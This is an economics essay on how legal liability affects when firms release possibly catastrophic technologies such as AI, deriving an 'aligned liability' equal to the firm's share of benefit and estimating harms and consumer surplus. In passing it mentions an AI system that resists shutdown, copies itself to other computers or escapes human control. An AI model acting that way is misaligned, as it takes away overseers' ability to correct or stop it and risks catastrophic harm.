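# Setting liability so that firms release catastrophically risky technology at the right time

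## Why a firm and the public can want different release dates

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Legal scholars began to treat it as an economic question around 1970, and economists have since worked out how the prospect of having to pay changes people's behavior, such as how carefully they drive and whether they drive at all. The prospect of paying also affects when firms release new technology.

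A firm with a finished technology that is probably safe but might cause a catastrophe can release it now, test it first and release it later if the tests find nothing, or never release it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, build an economic model of AI deployment around this choice. They say the model also fits other technologies whose risks appear only in testing and use, such as self-driving cars. Some AI developers may already face this choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that many people at those two companies doubt their employers can safely release the strongest models they now hold back.

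Releasing a technology immediately brings its gains sooner and shows whether it is safe, but if it is unsafe, everyone learns this from the catastrophe. Testing it first means giving up the gains during the testing period. In the model, safe technologies always pass the test, but so do some unsafe ones, so a pass lowers the risk without removing it.

### What the firm counts and what it leaves out

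Four amounts matter for the release decision. Private profit is what the firm earns from a technology that proves safe. For example, a manufacturer who spends $400 on a gas heater and sells it for $500 makes $100. External benefit is what everyone else gains beyond what they pay. If the buyer would have paid up to $900 for the heater, they gain $400, which economists call consumer surplus. Social harm is the whole loss to society if the technology proves unsafe, whoever bears it. Suppose the heater explodes and burns down three houses, causing a loss of $1 million. Liability is the part of that loss that the manufacturer has to pay. If a court awards the owners $300,000, the remaining $700,000 is external harm, which falls on the owners or their insurers.

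The court's award does not shrink the loss. It moves money from the manufacturer to the owners, and the social harm is $1 million whether the manufacturer pays all of it or none. In the model, then, liability does its work beforehand, through what the manufacturer does in the expectation of paying. (Outside the model it also insures victims and costs a good deal in lawyers and court time. Neither matters much for the release date.)

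An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The $700,000 is a standard example. Economists less often apply the word to consumer surplus, because the buyer takes part in the sale, but Choi and colleagues do, and that seems right for release dates. A manufacturer that postpones a good heater by a year takes its own lost profit into account, but has no reason to consider the customers whose houses stay cold in the meantime.

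### Two opposite errors

Comparing the three choices requires calculating their expected values. A choice's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a technology has a 2 percent chance of causing a $500 billion loss, the expected harm is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion, which is the average loss over many gambles of the same kind.

Suppose this technology, if safe, would bring the firm $1 billion in profit and everyone else $4 billion in benefits in each of two equally weighted periods. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the firm then withdraws it. A test in the first period would detect 90% of unsafe technologies.

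Releasing the technology immediately gives society a 98 percent chance of gaining $5 billion in each of two periods, for an expected benefit of $9.8 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the expected net loss is $0.2 billion. Testing first gives up one period of benefits, which leaves an expected $4.9 billion, but it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 0.2 percent and the expected harm to $1 billion. The expected net gain is then $3.9 billion, so society should wait for the test. The table compares these results with the firm's own under two levels of liability, in billions of dollars.

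| Whose account | Release now | Test, then release if clean | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | −0.20 | +3.90 | 0 |
| Firm liable for $10 billion | +1.76 | +0.96 | 0 |
| Firm liable for $500 billion | −8.04 | −0.02 | 0 |

A firm that owes only $10 billion releases now, which is too early, even if it is neither reckless nor misinformed. It uses the same 2 percent risk estimate as everyone else but bears only one fiftieth of the loss, so waiting for the test would lose it more in profit than the test could save it.

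A firm that owes the full $500 billion never releases. After testing, it would expect to earn $0.98 billion and owe $1 billion in damages, so it shelves a technology from which society could expect to gain $3.9 billion. Full liability can also delay a release. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, society does best with immediate release, which has an expected gain of $7.8 billion, compared with $4.7 billion after a test. But a firm that owes the full $100 billion expects a small loss from immediate release, so it tests first.

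This second kind of error is less intuitive than the first. Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes would be the right rule if the firm also collected all the benefit it creates, but the firm in the example collects only one fifth. Some liability between $10 billion and $500 billion must lead it to test first, as society would. Choi and colleagues find that this liability is the one at which the ratio of external harm to liability equals the ratio of external benefit to private profit.

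With these figures, releasing too early costs society $4.1 billion and never releasing costs $3.9 billion, but the two losses are similar only because of the particular figures used. The loss from never releasing cannot exceed the benefits that people go without, whereas the loss from releasing too early grows without limit as the catastrophe gets larger. Someone unsure how large the harm might be therefore has some reason to fear early release more.

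### Strict liability, negligence and Pigouvian taxes

The calculations above take the firm's liability as given, but in practice it depends on a legal rule as well as an amount. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence is by far the more common rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

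*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two American proposals that differ on whether taking reasonable care protects an AI developer from liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold a developer liable for not taking reasonable steps to restrict its models' hacking abilities, which is close to a negligence standard. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

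A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others. When the harm is uncertain, the state can charge the expected harm in advance, and the firm pays whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, the firm would pay $10 billion to release the technology immediately, or about $1 billion to release it after a clean test.

Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence both lead people to take the right amount of care if damages equal the harm and courts set the standard of care correctly. But the two rules differ in how much of the risky activity people choose to do. Suppose that driving carefully costs a driver $3 of effort per trip and still leaves $2 of expected harm to others. Under negligence, the careful driver never pays for accidents and so makes every trip worth more than $3. Under strict liability, the driver makes only the trips worth more than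 $5, which is the full cost of each trip. Negligence therefore leads to too many trips, and this excess matters more when more harm remains despite due care.

The same thing can happen with release dates. Suppose that courts treat testing before release as due care. A firm that skips the test then owes $500 billion if there is a catastrophe, a firm that tests owes nothing, and the firm in the example tests, as it should. Now suppose the harm from a possible catastrophe rises to $3 trillion. Even after a clean test, the expected harm is $6 billion against expected benefits of $4.9 billion, and society would prefer that nobody released the technology. The careful firm releases it anyway, because it has met the standard and would owe nothing for a catastrophe.

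Negligence is also harder for a court to apply than strict liability, because besides establishing the harm, the court must work out what the right precautions were and which ones the firm took. If it cannot say how long a careful developer would have waited, it can hardly call an early release careless, so the negligence rule does not constrain the release date. This is perhaps the best argument for strict liability when the concern is timing.

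This argument concerns the choice of rule and does not establish that the firm should pay for the full harm. In Shavell's basic model, strict liability with full damages leads to the right level of both activity and care because the injurer keeps all the benefit of the activity, as a driver who wants to get somewhere does. The table gives a different result because the firm keeps a fifth of the benefit and its customers get the rest, so full damages discourage it too much. A Pigouvian tax equal to the full expected harm has the same defect. The firm would owe about $1 billion for release after a clean test, so it would shelve the technology, as it does under full liability.

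### What is different about catastrophes

Most of this theory developed around frequent accidents, such as car crashes and house fires, which insurers can count. A manufacturer whose heaters catch fire will hear about it within a season or two. But a catastrophe from a new technology may happen once or never. In the example, 98 in 100 firms that released immediately would cause no catastrophe and could point to a clean record afterwards. Courts and regulators would also have no series of past cases from which to work out that the risk was 2 percent rather than 0.2 or 10 percent, and the results in the table depend heavily on that difference.

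The size of the loss is also hard to know. A court can value three burnt houses from house prices, but it has no comparable record for one of the risks that Choi and colleagues consider, a failure that hits hospitals, banks and power grids on the same day because they all rely on one AI system. The loss may exceed everything the firm owns. In that case, even if a court can award $500 billion, the firm will behave as if it owed only what it has.

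The table assumes that a firm can and does withdraw an unsafe product after one period of harm, which makes early release look better than it would if the harm continued. If withdrawal were impossible and the harm recurred, society's balance for immediate release would fall from −$0.2 billion to −$10.2 billion. The lower figure may be the better guide for software that others have copied or an AI system that resists shutdown.

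### Liability as an American policy on AI safety

How much developers should pay became a pressing question in the United States in the autumn of 2026, when the Trump administration chose liability over new AI safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks expected existing liability law to work better than new rules, although few precedents settle who pays when an AI system acts on its own. In an interview that Pringle (2026) recounts in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Bessent refused to shield developers from liability and said that they "can slow down any time they want to." His view implies that firms that expect to pay will wait when they should. Whether they will depends on how much they expect to pay, and the arithmetic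 above shows that paying for a small part of the harm or for all of it can lead a firm to choose the wrong date. The policy shifted in November, when the administration's AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next twelve months so that companies would be readier to report incidents, as Eastland (2026) reported in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. This proposal concerns action by regulators, not lawsuits by victims, but it shows officials considering a drawback of liability that the simple model omits, which is that a firm that fears having to pay may keep quiet about what went wrong. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, objects to choosing between liability and regulation. He wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, and doesn't see that as an argument against regulating them.

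## Calculating the liability that makes the two dates match

To find the right liability, Choi and colleagues use a model with one firm and two periods, like the earlier example. The firm and the public agree on the prior risk, λ, the probability that the technology is unsafe. A safe technology brings a private profit of B and an external benefit of C in each period of use. An unsafe technology does social harm of D in the period it is released. The firm pays L of that harm and then withdraws the technology.

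Choi and colleagues set B to 1, so all the other amounts are multiples of one period's profit. If the firm would earn $2 billion per period, a harm of 40 means $80 billion.

A firm that waits uses the first period to run a test that exposes an unsafe technology with probability β, the detection rate. If 20 of 100 technologies are unsafe and β is 80 percent, all 80 safe technologies pass, but so do 4 of the unsafe ones. The risk that remains after a pass is therefore 4 in 84, or just under 5 percent. In general, it is λ(1 − β)/(1 − λβ), where λ is the prior risk.

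The model also uses a weight, δ, for how much second-period gains and losses count relative to first-period ones. It is below 1 for someone who prefers gains sooner, but it can exceed 1 if the second period is much longer than the first.

These amounts give the expected payoff from each choice.

| Choice | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL | (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD |
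| Test, then release if clean | δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L] | δ[(1 − λ)(1 + C) − λ(1 − β)D] |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

A firm that releases now has a 1 − λ chance of earning 1 in the first period and another 1, weighted by δ, in the second. It has a λ chance of owing L. A firm that tests first earns nothing until the second period, but it owes L only if the technology is unsafe and the test misses this, which has probability λ(1 − β). Society's payoffs have the same form, with the whole benefit, 1 + C, replacing the profit and the whole harm, D, replacing the liability. L is a transfer, so it does not appear in society's column.

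### The risks at which the best choice changes

At a low enough prior risk the firm releases immediately, and at a high enough one it never releases. To find where it switches from releasing now to testing first, compare the two payoffs. Releasing now is better if

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL > δ(1 − λ) − δλ(1 − β)L.

Subtracting δ(1 − λ) from both sides and collecting the terms in L gives

1 − λ > λL[1 − δ(1 − β)].

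The left side is the first-period profit the firm gives up by waiting, and the right side is the expected liability it avoids. Solving for λ gives the threshold in the first row of the next table, and the same steps give the other two.

| Comparison | Firm prefers the earlier release if λ is below | Society prefers it if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Release now or test first | 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L) | (1 + C)/(1 + C + [1 − δ(1 − β)]D) |
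| Test first or never release | 1/(1 + (1 − β)L) | (1 + C)/(1 + C + (1 − β)D) |
| Release now or never release | (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L) | (1 + δ)(1 + C)/((1 + δ)(1 + C) + D) |

Which of these thresholds matter depends on the test's detection rate. Proposition 1 of the paper describes the firm's decision. If the detection rate is above δ/(1 + δ), the firm releases now at low risks, tests first at intermediate risks and never releases at high risks. The first two rows give the boundaries between these ranges. If the detection rate is below δ/(1 + δ), the firm never tests. It releases now if the risk is below the threshold in the third row. Otherwise, it never releases.

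With equally weighted periods, δ/(1 + δ) is one half, so a test that misses more than half of unsafe technologies is useless to the firm. For example, with a liability of 10, a test that catches 40 percent of them makes a later release profitable only at risks below 14 percent, and at all those risks releasing now is more profitable. This is because a success earns money in both periods, while the firm loses L at most once, since it can withdraw the technology after a catastrophe.

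Proposition 2 states the same pattern for society, with society's thresholds in place of the firm's. The cutoff for a useful test is again δ/(1 + δ), which depends on neither the liability nor the harm. The firm and society therefore always agree on whether a test is good enough to justify a delay at some level of risk, and can disagree only about which levels of risk justify one.

Proposition 3 compares the two sets of thresholds. Dividing the top and bottom of each of society's formulas by 1 + C turns it into the firm's formula with D/(1 + C) in place of L. If L is smaller than D/(1 + C), all the firm's thresholds are too high, and it accepts risks that society would not. If L is larger, they are all too low. They match society's thresholds only if

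L = D/(1 + C).

This is the aligned liability. Rearranging it gives the alignment condition described earlier, (D − L)/L = C/B. In other words, the firm's share of the harm must equal its share of the benefit. A firm that keeps a tenth of the benefit of its technology should pay for a tenth of the harm.

In the earlier example, a firm earns $1 billion of every $5 billion in benefits and might cause a loss of $500 billion. Its aligned liability is therefore a fifth of the loss, or $100 billion. At that liability, the firm expects to lose $0.04 billion if it releases now and to gain $0.78 billion if it tests first, so it tests, which is also the better choice for society.

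### A worked example

Suppose C = 3, D = 40, δ = 1 and β = 0.8. The firm keeps one quarter of the benefit, the catastrophe would cost 40 times the firm's profit per period, both periods count equally, and the test catches four in five unsafe technologies. The aligned liability is 40/4 = 10, which gives the firm the same thresholds as society. Both switch from releasing now to testing first at a risk of 1/(1 + 0.8 × 10) = 1/9, or 11 percent, and give up on release at 1/(1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1/3, or 33 percent.

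| | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | below 11% | 11% to 33% | above 33% |
| Firm with L = 2 | below 38% | 38% to 71% | above 71% |
| Firm with L = 10 | below 11% | 11% to 33% | above 33% |
| Firm with L = 40 | below 3% | 3% to 11% | above 11% |

A firm that owes the full 40 makes the wrong choice at every risk from 3 to 33 percent. It tests technologies that society would release at once and shelves any that society would test. A firm that owes only 2 makes the wrong choice at every risk from 11 to 71 percent. At a prior risk of 60 percent, it tests the technology and releases it after a clean result, although nearly one in four technologies that pass is unsafe.

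At a prior risk of 20 percent, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Release now | Test first | Never release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0 | Test first |
| Firm with L = 2 | +1.2 | +0.72 | 0 | Release now |
| Firm with L = 10 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | Test first |
| Firm with L = 40 | −6.4 | −0.8 | 0 | Never release |

For society, releasing now is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 40 = −1.6, while testing is worth 1.6. Under the low liability the firm releases now, so society's loss is 3.2. Under full liability, the loss is 1.6.

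At this risk, the firm tests first if it owes anything between 5 and 20, so whoever sets the liability at 10 could be off by a factor of two in either direction without doing harm. There is less room for error near a threshold. At a risk of 12 percent, for example, a firm that owes 9 releases immediately when it should test. But a mistake there also does less harm, because society is almost indifferent between the two choices. It gains 2.24 from immediate release, compared with 2.56 from testing first. The exact formula matters most to a legislator who must fix one rule for technologies with many different risks. Someone setting the liability for a single technology of known risk only needs to choose a value in the right range.

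### Why one liability works at every threshold

A single value of L corrects three different thresholds because it makes the firm's payoffs proportional to society's. At a risk of 20 percent, for example, a liability of 10 gives the firm payoffs of −0.4, +0.4 and 0, which are one quarter of society's −1.6, +1.6 and 0.

The same holds for any plan the firm might follow, however complicated. Every plan leads to some expected amount of safe use, G, and some expected number of catastrophes, H, with later ones weighted by δ. Society values the plan at (1 + C)G − DH. The firm values it at G − LH. If L = D/(1 + C), the firm's value is

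G − DH/(1 + C) = [(1 + C)G − DH]/(1 + C),

which is society's value divided by 1 + C. Someone who receives a fixed quarter of a total, losses included, does best by making the total as large as possible. The firm therefore ranks all plans as society does, and the thresholds match because they are the points at which the ranking changes.

Economists have long applied this principle to agents, such as employees and managers, who make decisions on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Ross (1973) discusses a version that Wilson proposed a few years earlier. If the agent's satisfaction with every outcome equals the principal's satisfaction multiplied by a positive constant, plus or minus another constant, the agent always chooses what the principal most wants. Because the added or subtracted constant doesn't affect the agent's choice, a firm that has already spent $5 billion on development,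 or that receives a government grant whatever it decides, makes the same choice as it would without that expense or grant.

Spending that depends on the firm's choice, such as spending on safety, would break the proportionality because the firm would pay all of it and not just its quarter. Choi and colleagues leave out such spending, and testing in the model takes time but no money.

### Which assumptions matter

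The proportionality can be used to quickly check the model's other assumptions. If changing one of them alters G and H but leaves the firm's shares of benefit and harm unchanged, the aligned liability stays the same, though the release dates may move.

The number of periods, for example, changes the firm's and society's risk thresholds for release together. If there were only one period and no test, both would release when the risk was below 1/(1 + L), which is 9 percent with a liability of 10. Adding a second period raises both thresholds for releasing now rather than never to 17 percent, because a release in the first period shows whether it is worth continuing. The thresholds would also rise together with 20 periods.

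Liability for a quarter of the harm also makes the two dates match when the firm cannot withdraw an unsafe technology, provided the quarter is calculated on the whole loss, including the part that comes after the lawsuit. Suppose the catastrophe recurs in the second period. In the example, society would then want immediate release only if the risk is below 5 percent, instead of 11 percent. A firm that owes 10 each time would make the same choice. But if a court awards 10 once for a harm of 40 that happens twice, the firm pays only an eighth of the harm and still releases immediately at risks up to 11 percent.

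*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a quite different model, set in continuous time, in which each of many sectors can switch to a faster-growing technology that might prove disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors cannot switch back. The firm in each sector keeps everything it produces but may bear only part of the damage. It follows the same adoption rule as society, except that it counts only the damage it bears, so it adopts too early. To correct this, the firm must face the full damage, through liability or through a tax on use equal to the expected damage it does not bear. This is the alignment condition for a firm that keeps the whole benefit, where C = 0 and so L = D. If firms kept only a quarter of what both the old and the new technology produce, by the same reasoning they should bear a quarter of the damage.

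The firm's share of the benefit must also stay the same over time, and this assumption is less safe. New products often start out expensive and get cheaper, so customers gain more from them later. Suppose the external benefit is 3 in the first period and 7 in the second, while the firm earns 1 in each. The firm then gets a quarter of the total benefit in the first period but only an eighth in the second. In the worked example, it would need a liability of 10 to choose correctly between releasing now and testing first, and a liability of 5 to choose correctly between testing first and never releasing. Since no single amount does both, a regulator could pick a liability in between and accept some errors, or make the amount depend on the release date.

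#### Risk neutrality

The firm and society in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected values. A society that would pay $20 billion to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion is not risk-neutral, because the expected loss is only $10 billion.

If the gains from the technology are small compared with everything people already have, it is enough to replace the harm in the calculation with a larger sum that reflects how much people want to avoid it. If they treat a loss of 40 as if it were 80, the aligned liability rises from 10 to 20. If they treat it as 200, the aligned liability is 50, which is more than the harm. Choi and colleagues assume that liability never exceeds the harm, so their model excludes this case, but it follows from the same reasoning and amounts to an argument for punitive damages.

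The correction fails when the gains are very large. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of human extinction in each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
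|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, none of these three societies should use the AI at all. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so we can learn little about real AI from them. But the example shows that reasonable people who agree about the risk and the economic gain can disagree greatly about whether to proceed. It also shows why the simple correction fails. When a technology makes people several times richer, the later gains are worth less to them than the earlier ones, while a risk-neutral firm values each dollar of profit equally, so the firm's profit is no longer a constant share of what the benefit is worth to people.

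The firm may also dislike risk. Shareholders who own many companies can absorb the failure of one, but its managers can't, and they may treat a liability of 10 as if it were 15. They would then test or shelve technologies that society wants released, and a lower liability would bring their decisions closer to what society wants. Ross identifies the pairs of attitudes to risk for which a sharing rule can both divide the risk efficiently and make the agent want what the principal wants. In all of them the rule is linear, so the agent gets a fixed share of the result plus or minus a fixed sum. The equal-shares rule therefore still works under some kinds of risk aversion, but not all.

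### Learning about harm from use

In the worked example, society waits because it has a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies. AI developers probably don't have such a test, at least for some kinds of harm. Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harm. Learning from use generally favors faster adoption, particularly if the adoption is reversible.

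Gans's argument is a reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that society should adopt a risky technology slowly. In one of their calculations, with a 20 percent chance that the technology will eventually prove disastrous, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology also does more damage. But their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning. It suits drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a trial as they do afterwards, but is much less suited to harms that depend on how millions of people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers as examples of such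 harms.

In a draft of the article, Gans (2024) sets out a two-period model in which society chooses how widely to adopt a technology, from not at all to everywhere. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. The probability that the harm becomes visible in the first period equals the extent of adoption, so it is 100% if the technology is used everywhere, 10% if it is used in a tenth of the economy, and zero if nobody uses it.

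If society can withdraw the technology, partial adoption is never best. Society should adopt it everywhere if the prior risk is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), and otherwise not at all. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff used to derive the formula requires a plus.) To match the worked example, set b to 4 and d to 44, because a harmful technology in this model still delivers its benefit of 4, which reduces the net harm to 40. The threshold is then 17 percent, the same as in the model of Choi and colleagues when the only options are to release now or never. If people could learn nothing from use, the threshold would be 9 percent.

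If society cannot withdraw the technology, partial adoption can be best. Solving the model with the same numbers gives the following results.

| | Nobody learns anything | People learn from use |
|---|---|---|
| Society can withdraw the technology | everywhere below 9% | everywhere below 17% |
| Society cannot withdraw it | everywhere below 9% | everywhere below 5%, partly from 5% to 11%, not at all above that |

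Learning from use therefore makes society more cautious about irreversible technologies that it would otherwise have adopted everywhere, such as one with a 7 percent risk. It also justifies trying, on a limited scale, some that society would otherwise have rejected, such as one with a 10 percent risk. At a 9 percent risk, the best plan is to adopt the technology in half the economy and extend it everywhere if no harm appears.

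In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly recommends more small experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage, and institutions that make adoption easier to reverse.

This advice has a serious limit for the catastrophes that liability is meant to deter, because it assumes that a tenth of the use does a tenth of the damage. That is plausible for lost jobs or bad homework, but much less so for an AI system that could help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers, where one user or one copy may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A small release of such a system risks nearly the whole loss, in return for a fraction of the benefit and a smaller chance of learning anything in time. The argument for early use is also weaker when people can learn that a technology is unsafe only by suffering the catastrophe.

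Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about harm without using the technology, while Gans's model of learning from use corresponds to a detection rate of zero. In the worked example, society should test a technology with a prior risk of 14 percent if the test catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies, and release it immediately if the test catches only 40 percent. A better test can therefore be a reason to wait longer. Someone who wants AI developers to delay a release needs to show that the developers would learn enough in the meantime to justify the delay.

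None of this changes the aligned liability, as long as what people learn from a release benefits the firm and everyone else in the same proportion as before. A firm that receives a quarter of the benefit and pays for a quarter of the harm would also choose the right size for a trial release. The proportion changes if other firms learn from the release, because the first firm takes the risk and its rivals gain the information without taking that risk. This is one of several reasons the calculation is harder with two firms.

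## Estimating the harm, the profit and the benefit to others

Applying the alignment condition requires estimates of the social harm, the private profit and the external benefit, but not of the prior risk. A legislature that makes firms pay a fixed share of the harm needs to estimate only the profit and the external benefit, because a court can measure the harm afterwards. If it sets a dollar amount instead, it must also estimate the harm in advance.

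### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

Insurers usually estimate future losses from records of past ones. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing a method the American government uses for terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a program in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has run a yearly data call, in which insurers estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017.

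The Treasury describes each attack in enough detail for an insurer to work out which of its customers would be affected and what it would owe them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over several data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury specifies where the plane explodes, what kinds of buildings it hits and how long the cloud service takes to recover. In one modeled attack, on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

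The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and Carpenter and colleagues want a similar one for AI. They argue that insurers already know how to value much of the damage, since a cyberattack or a biological weapon does the same kinds of harm whether or not AI helped make it. This argument is convincing for harms with a close precedent, but less so for a global failure in which one disaster sets off others. They accept that the AI program might have to become much larger to cover such cases.

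In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of the idea. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, can then estimate how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss per year.

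For the harm, the aligned liability depends only on D, the cost of a catastrophe if one happens. Multiplying D by the probability of a catastrophe would count the risk twice, because the firm already weighs the liability by that probability when it decides about release. If an unsafe technology could fail in several ways, D is the average loss across them. Suppose it would cause losses of $50 billion in 90 cases out of 100, $500 billion in nine, and $20 trillion in one. The average is $290 billion, of which $200 billion comes from the worst case. A team that overlooked that case would put D at about $91 billion, however carefully it estimated the other losses.

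An estimate of harm is too low if it counts only what insurers pay or what the event destroys, even if it covers every scenario. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. Most of the rest is lost economic output.

Simple multiplication may be enough to estimate harms that happen often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of extra attempts by their success rate and the loss per success. For a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this gives about $56 billion. But if one of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be too.

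At the other extreme, D depends on moral choices as much as on economic ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which assigns costs to published scenarios of AI escaping human control, cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost $600 trillion, about $75,000 per person now alive. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make the total over a hundred times larger. Neither figure includes people who would have been born later.

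### What a release adds to the firm's profit

Company accounts are a poor guide to private profit. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, although its profit margin was 15 percent by its own adjusted measure (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. A regulator who used operating results to estimate B would have had a positive figure for Anthropic in the second quarter and a negative one in the third.

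The accounts include costs that the release doesn't change, such as training the model and developing its successors. Only the revenue from the release and the cost of earning it matter for the release date. If a finished model would bring in $8 billion a year and cost $3 billion a year to run and sell, B is $5 billion a year, even if the company as a whole loses money.

### Asking people what they would accept to give a product up

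Consumer surplus doesn't appear in anyone's accounts, so economists estimate it by asking people. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each amount traces a demand curve, and the area under the curve gives the average value of a month's access.

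In March 2026, users would have accepted an average of $124.50 to give up generative AI tools for a month. Half would have accepted about $11 or less, so a minority who value the tools highly account for most of the total. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The newest survey, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates the annual surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown.

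These figures are already net of the price, because someone who gives up a $20 subscription also saves $20 and so will accept a smaller payment. The answers are hypothetical, and the true average may be higher because 12 percent of people refused even $500. The surveys also leave out gains to employers and effects on people who don't use AI.

The table compares the surplus with developers' revenue. The 2024 figures come from Collis and Brynjolfsson, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

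| | American consumer surplus per year | Developers' revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $97 billion | $7 billion, from the United States |
| 2025 | $116 billion | $14 billion, from consumers worldwide |
| Mid-2026 | $183 billion | $108 billion, from all customers worldwide (OpenAI and Anthropic only, third quarter times four) |

The ratio of surplus to revenue falls from about 14 in the first row to less than 2 in the last, but much of this fall comes from the change in what the revenue covers. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), and the surveys don't measure what those businesses gain. The two companies also count sales through partners differently.

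The 2025 row is the most useful because both figures concern consumers. If all $14 billion had been profit, and all of it had come from Americans, developers would have kept 11 percent of the total gain. Since neither is true, their share was probably smaller, so the aligned liability would probably be below 11 percent of the harm.

### Nordhaus's 2 percent

The historical average is lower still. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2 percent of the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the figure as about 3 percent.)

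If a firm keeps 2 percent of the benefit, C is 49 and the aligned liability is 2 percent of the harm, or $10 billion for a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The firm in the first example faced the same liability and released too early, but its technology brought everyone else $4 billion per period. If it had brought them $49 billion, society would also have wanted immediate release, because the expected benefit would have been $98 billion and the expected harm $10 billion.

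I would not be the only reader to find 2 percent alarmingly low.

It is an average over a whole economy, including many innovators whose rivals copied them quickly. A developer that sells access to a model few others can build may keep much more.

### What biases the ratio

C covers everyone except the firm, so it includes rivals and bystanders as well as customers. A survey of customers misses both.

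Some of a firm's profit usually comes at its rivals' expense. In the running example, the firm earns 1, its customers gain 3 and the harm is 40, which gives an aligned liability of 10. If rivals lose 0.8 in profit, the net benefit to others, C, is only 2.2 and the aligned liability rises to 12.5. The surveys of AI users have a related problem because they ask about giving up every chatbot at once. Someone who would want $124.50 to give up all chatbots might want very little to switch from one to another, so one more model may add far less value than the survey average.

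A safe product can also hurt people who neither make nor buy it, such as the neighbors of a noisy data center or the victims of fraud that AI makes easier. Suppose customers gain 0.5 and these third parties lose 0.9. C is then −0.4, and the aligned liability is 40/0.6, or about 67. This is more than the harm because the firm's profit of 1 is more than society's total gain of 0.6.

A government could instead charge the firm 0.9 per period for the damage its safe product does. The firm would then keep 0.1 of a total gain of 0.6, and the aligned liability for a catastrophe would fall to a sixth of the harm, or about 7. Before setting the firm's liability for a catastrophe, a regulator therefore needs to know which everyday harms the firm already pays for.

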